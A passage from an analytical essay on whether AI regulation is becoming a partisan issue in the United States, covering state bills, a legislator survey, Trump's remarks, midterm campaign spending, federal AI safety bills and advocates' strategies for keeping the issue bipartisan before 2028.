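A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition, and some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one. The bill covered schools as well as police, which may have kept the parties from treating it as another argument about policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, or looking for the policy field where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

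The triggers are hard to separate because several changed at once. The Illinois amendment was stricter than the earlier law and also raised the issue of race. The facial recognition bill covered schools, but it also had six academics testify for it and only two witnesses, both from the industry, testify against it. The study includes only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that failed because of a party fight.

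The survey is weaker evidence because too few legislators replied to establish that the parties agreed. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and about 2% replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A difference between the parties therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points. For example, 70% of the Democrats and 61% of the Republicans would support privacy legislation, so true support could be anywhere from 8 points higher among Republicans to 26 points higher among Democrats.

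The widest gaps are more reliable. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more supportive of formal government regulation (67% against 38%). Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about self-driving cars. The division seems to have come more from older arguments about policing and the size of government than from AI itself.

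### Signals from Trump and the 2028 contenders

The clearest signal towards sorting came from Trump on 14 September 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" on social media and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. His supporters see those as Democratic attacks on him, so the comparison placed the warnings on the Democratic side. He also redefined the problem as a danger coming from the people giving the warnings.

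Trump's actions in office are harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration as already, in effect, requiring approval before companies release such models. A Republican who follows AI policy closely might conclude that Trump takes the danger seriously, but far more voters have probably heard him call it a hoax than have heard about the auditors.

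Democrats who may run for president are talking about technology much more than they used to. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 X posts from the accounts of 21 possible contenders. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between the start of 2026 and mid-October, and mentions in press releases nearly tripled.

The numbers measure attention to technology in general, and many of the mentions were about data centres or banning phones in schools. Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the analysis, which did not count Republicans' posts. If Republicans' mentions rose as fast, the figures would show that the issue was becoming more prominent, but not that one party was claiming it. Still, a Democrat who follows several of these politicians now hears criticism of the industry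 regularly, which was not true when Pew found the parties level in 2025.

Republican voters hear more disagreement from their own side. Mills and Curi name Ron DeSantis among the loudest Republicans on state regulation of AI. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. Reason magazine reported in 2025 that the bill would fine developers $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying with the programme. Hawley is therefore proposing substantial regulation, and he and DeSantis could both seek the presidency.

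The Republican dissenters also give reasons that their voters don't have to see as Democratic. DeSantis defends states' authority, and Hawley talks about workers and children. That makes them more useful for preventing sorting than a Republican who only endorsed a Democratic bill. But neither can reach as many Republicans as Trump can, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, sided with Trump by warning against smothering innovation and declining to act on AI before the November election.

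A scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has given other Republicans a reason to criticize the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in early December about the diversion of chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Republicans have long treated competition with China as their issue, so they can demand control of AI chips without seeming to side with Democrats. However, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) links the affair to Trump, saying that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after pressure from the president. If Democrats make the scandal mainly about Trump, Republicans will have more reason to defend the company.

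### Campaign money that avoided the subject

AI industry spending may have slowed sorting in the 2026 midterms, though that was not its purpose. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that a fund called Leading the Future raised $125 million to oppose candidates of either party who favoured regulating AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm. The fund also supported Democrats and Republicans through separate affiliates.

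Some Democrats responded by keeping quiet about AI. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report from September that strategists in three leading House races had advised candidates to do this because they feared attacks by technology groups. Voters in those districts would have had less chance to learn that caution about AI was a Democratic position. Three races are too few to show how many candidates followed such advice, and those who did may have been planning to talk about prices anyway.

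*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival group that favours safeguards, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races. The money went mostly to advertisements, which rarely mentioned AI. Such spending can make legislators afraid to support a bill even if it doesn't change what voters think of AI. Fossil-fuel money seems to have had a similar effect in the debate over climate change.

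Other groups wanted voters to think about AI. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans from Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that in polls the group commissioned in the four districts, voters trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. The vote was on Trump's whole tax and spending bill, which contained the moratorium on state AI laws, so it is weak evidence of what the four members thought of AI. But voters who saw the advertisements learned that Republicans had tried to stop AI rules and Democrats objected.

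Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, ran advertisements against candidates of both parties. A voter who sees both a Republican and a Democrat criticized for helping AI companies learns little about which party to support. For a group that wants strict rules without sorting, this is a better model than Tomorrow Together's campaign, although it gives up the help of a party that might want to adopt the issue.

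Democrats may soon claim the issue. For *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, all of whom wanted the party to be more aggressive. Winsor also cites a poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of large technology companies, social media and AI. Campaign strategists see an opportunity in a popular position that neither party holds. Ten days after the election, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported another Democratic effort to address voters' concerns before 2028.

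Elon Musk's spending pushed in the same direction. He gave more than $400 million, more than any other donor in the midterms, and his money helped several Republicans. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, used Musk's spending against his opponent while calling for a ban on superintelligence. Colorado's contest over insurance also set business against its critics.

AI companies have not all been on the same side, however. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI urged members of Congress on 9 September to pass AI safety legislation, although its president was funding a campaign against supporters of regulation. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republican legislators placed much more importance on listening to private companies than Democratic legislators did. An industry request for regulation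 might therefore persuade Republicans who would ignore the same request from a civil rights group. Trump tried to discredit such requests in his September post by asking when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them.

### A statement anyone could sign

The broadest alliance on AI risk formed around a very short statement issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative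 broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

The statement gave voters in both parties a familiar figure who took the danger seriously, but it did not specify who would enforce a ban or what the penalties would be. Jacobson and colleagues found that politicians who agree on a broad concern can divide once someone proposes a specific policy. This happened when the idea reached Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

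Bannon might accept the ban but object to the department. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans' support for expanding government capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower than Democrats'. Sanders is also one of the best-known figures on the American left, so many Republicans can tell from his name alone which side the bill is on. The statement has not led to any law so far.

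### Neighbours against data centres

Local opposition to data centres has achieved far more. Voters in Republican and Democratic areas of Ohio passed bans in November, and Mills and Curi report that politicians have proposed bans in states led by either party. People can join the opposition for purely local reasons, and town councils and zoning boards usually make decisions about data centres with little regard to party.

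The alliance's local focus is its strength but also its main limitation. A ban in one town may only move a building to the next, and it doesn't make AI systems safer. It could still affect how people see AI, as the text about energy use did in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

The alliance could also split along party lines if the fight moved to Congress. Matt Little, a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota, wanted a national ban on building data centres. In Kahan's account, a similar move into legislatures made the HPV vaccine divisive. By the end of October, New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium. If other Democratic states follow and Republican ones refuse, neighbours who now agree about a local data centre may begin to hear that the issue divides their parties.

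### Federal bills and who sponsored them

Bills test an alliance more strictly than statements do, because sponsors have to defend specific powers and penalties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks later they introduced the draft's rules for the most advanced AI as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

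Gold reported in September that senators from both parties were also preparing a bill (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Stan describes a Senate draft that would have combined federal power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies and the preemption of state laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This combination would offer something to both Democrats and the industry's Republican allies.

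The table lists the main bills by their leading sponsors.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill (Solender) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (*Congress moves at tech pace*) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Create federal oversight of the most advanced AI | Trahan has revised it |
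| FRONTIER Act, revised (Hashim and colleagues) | Trahan (D) | Rely on outside organizations to check models, with no binding federal safety standards | No formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act (Hashim and colleagues) | Schiff (D) | Require approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Hashim and colleagues) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
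| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced in September |

Stricter tools do not always drive Republicans away. Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports the one they consider strongest, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, even though it is the least prescriptive of the three.

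One possible explanation is that the bill lets each sponsor define the problem differently. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, while Maloy talks about clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. None of the three serious bills would override stronger state laws. Such preemption had been a way to win over Republicans close to the industry, but leaving it out may appeal to Republicans who care more about states' authority. But the bill has only one Republican sponsor, so Maloy's own convictions could explain the difference just as well.

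Legislators can also keep Republican support for AI bills by leaving out subjects Republicans oppose. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that a bipartisan draft did not mention discrimination or bias by AI models, a subject Republicans had come to reject. Idaho's legislators reached unanimity in much the same way. But a law written this way ignores a problem many Democrats care about, and they may demand that the subject be put back once they have the votes.

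None of this activity has yet produced a major law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats will control Congress from January, so their leaders can schedule votes, but most Senate bills need 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A strict AI law will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats could also pass a bill through the House on their own, knowing it would fail, so that they could run advertisements saying Republicans opposed it. This would speed up sorting.

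### What people who fear AI disagree about

People who want stronger action on AI risk disagree about how to keep the issue from becoming partisan, as climate policy did. Some argue for staying out of all other political causes. They accept that regulating companies and negotiating treaties is politics, but they see no need to add opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. Someone who warns that AI may kill everyone but spends most of the day arguing about zoning may seem not to believe the warning, and listeners who dislike that person's other opinions have a reason to reject the warning too.

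If an advocate expresses three unrelated opinions and each puts off an independent random 30% of listeners, about 34% of listeners will be put off by none of them (0.7³). Americans' opinions on different issues tend to go together, so the same people would often object to all three and the real loss would be smaller. But most of those people would belong to one party, which is worse if the aim is to prevent sorting.

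The main weakness of this strategy is that AI policy can divide people even when advocates avoid other causes. Strict rules threaten powerful companies, and many voters already associate regulation with Democrats. Merkley and Stecula's study of climate change found that Republicans reacted against Democratic politicians, and no movement can keep those politicians silent. Avoiding other causes probably does more to keep Republican legislators willing to take a meeting than to change how voters see the issue. But it takes little effort, so even a small benefit could justify it.

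Others want to build a mass movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that warnings about AI will never match the industry's money and influence without the backing of large groups of voters. Those voters care most about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in one poll, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

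Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that if such a movement takes up everyone's complaints, politicians could satisfy it with a child safety law or a pause on data centres and leave out the danger of losing control of AI. He also thinks it could waste the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. A campaign against billionaires could also lead to sorting, because it may attract left-wing organizers first and come to look like their cause.

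The data centre votes suggest that a popular movement need not belong to one party, but they also support Leicht's point that popular demands may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A movement would have to link its popular demands to that risk deliberately, for instance by asking every candidate it helps on data centres to support independent testing of advanced models. It would also have to keep the public from seeing it as violent. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April, the activist group PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence.

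A quieter approach is to legislate early, before most voters have taken sides. Legislators can bargain more easily when they won't be attacked for it in advertisements. The FRONTIER Act had six original sponsors, three from each party. The quiet introduction of the hepatitis B vaccine also gives some reason to think this approach could work.

But leaders can easily ignore a bill that few voters know about, and 11 bills stuck between committee and the House floor are a fair example. Solender reports that new cross-party efforts appeared only after current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about the companies' products. Secrecy can also create distrust, and Transformer blames the AI safety community's preference for private meetings for suspicion on both the left and the right. A quiet agreement may also be weak. Jacobson and colleagues warn that Republicans may accept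 mild rules to fend off stronger ones while Democrats see them as a first step, which would only postpone the conflict.

The most pessimistic group thinks these choices matter little. Once voters care enough about AI, politicians will compete over it, and in a two-party system each side has an incentive to attack the other's position. Primary elections make compromise even riskier. On this view, AI will be a party issue by 2028 whatever campaigners do, so they should get what legislation they can passed before then and try not to draw voters' attention to AI sooner than necessary.

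Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of countries suggests that salience does not always have that effect. Solender also points out that after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed large infrastructure and semiconductor laws and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with support from both parties. Attitudes to guns were already thoroughly sorted by party, so even a partisan issue can produce a law when events make doing nothing look worse than acting.

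As the pessimists say, campaigners can't control what Trump says or what Democrats advertise. But the events of 2026 count against waiting in silence, because public alarm gave the cross-party bills much of their momentum. A more promising approach is to have a bill that Republicans have already helped write ready for when an accident or a warning makes voters demand action. But if the alarm comes before that bill is ready, the parties may write separate ones.

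### Signs to watch before November 2028

Several events over the next two years, some of them early, will show whether the forces speeding up sorting are stronger than those preventing it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately proposed creating a bipartisan House committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which they now have. The deadline for hiring safety auditors comes even sooner.

| Event | Faster sorting | Restraint |
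|---|---|---|
| The administration's 31 December deadline for auditors | Trump drops it or mocks it | He enforces it and takes credit |
| Lieu's proposed House committee | Republicans boycott it, or Democrats never create it | Both parties join and agree on recommendations |
| Sponsors of strict federal bills in 2027 | Maloy leaves or remains alone | Republicans from several states join |
| State moratoriums on data centres | Only Democratic states pass them | A Republican state passes one |
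| Campaign advertisements | Each party attacks the other over AI | Groups on both sides of the issue keep backing candidates of both parties |
| Republican primaries | Support for AI rules becomes a disqualification | Candidates who want strict rules win |

Primaries are probably the best test. If supporting AI rules hurt candidates in a party's primaries, as accepting climate science came to hurt Republicans, that would be a sign that sorting had reached the party's politicians. A pledge against AI rules, like the Americans for Prosperity pledge on climate laws, would be an early sign. An analyst in GZERO Media's report suggests watching whether a politician who emphasizes AI comes to dominate either party, as Trump did with trade.

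*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds that the front-runners for 2028 have already taken clearly different positions. These differences would slow sorting if they fell within a party and speed it up if they fell between the parties. For example, if Hawley or DeSantis argued for strict rules in a Republican debate and another candidate repeated Trump's position, voters would see that a loyal Republican could hold either view.

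Changes in sponsorship are easier to count but also easier to misinterpret. Ten Republican sponsors would mean less if all of them were retiring than if they faced primaries. The SAFE AI Act's timing also matters because most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, during the final weeks of the presidential campaign, and the candidates might argue about whether to keep a law that companies had only just begun to follow.

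The most useful early sign may be the share of Republicans with no opinion of how Trump has handled AI, which was 42% in September 2026. If most of them come to approve and become less worried about AI, his signals are probably influencing them. If they decide that he has handled it badly, Republican candidates will have a reason to break with him. The party's next nominee could also change course, but Republican voters might not follow, as John McCain found with climate change in 2008.
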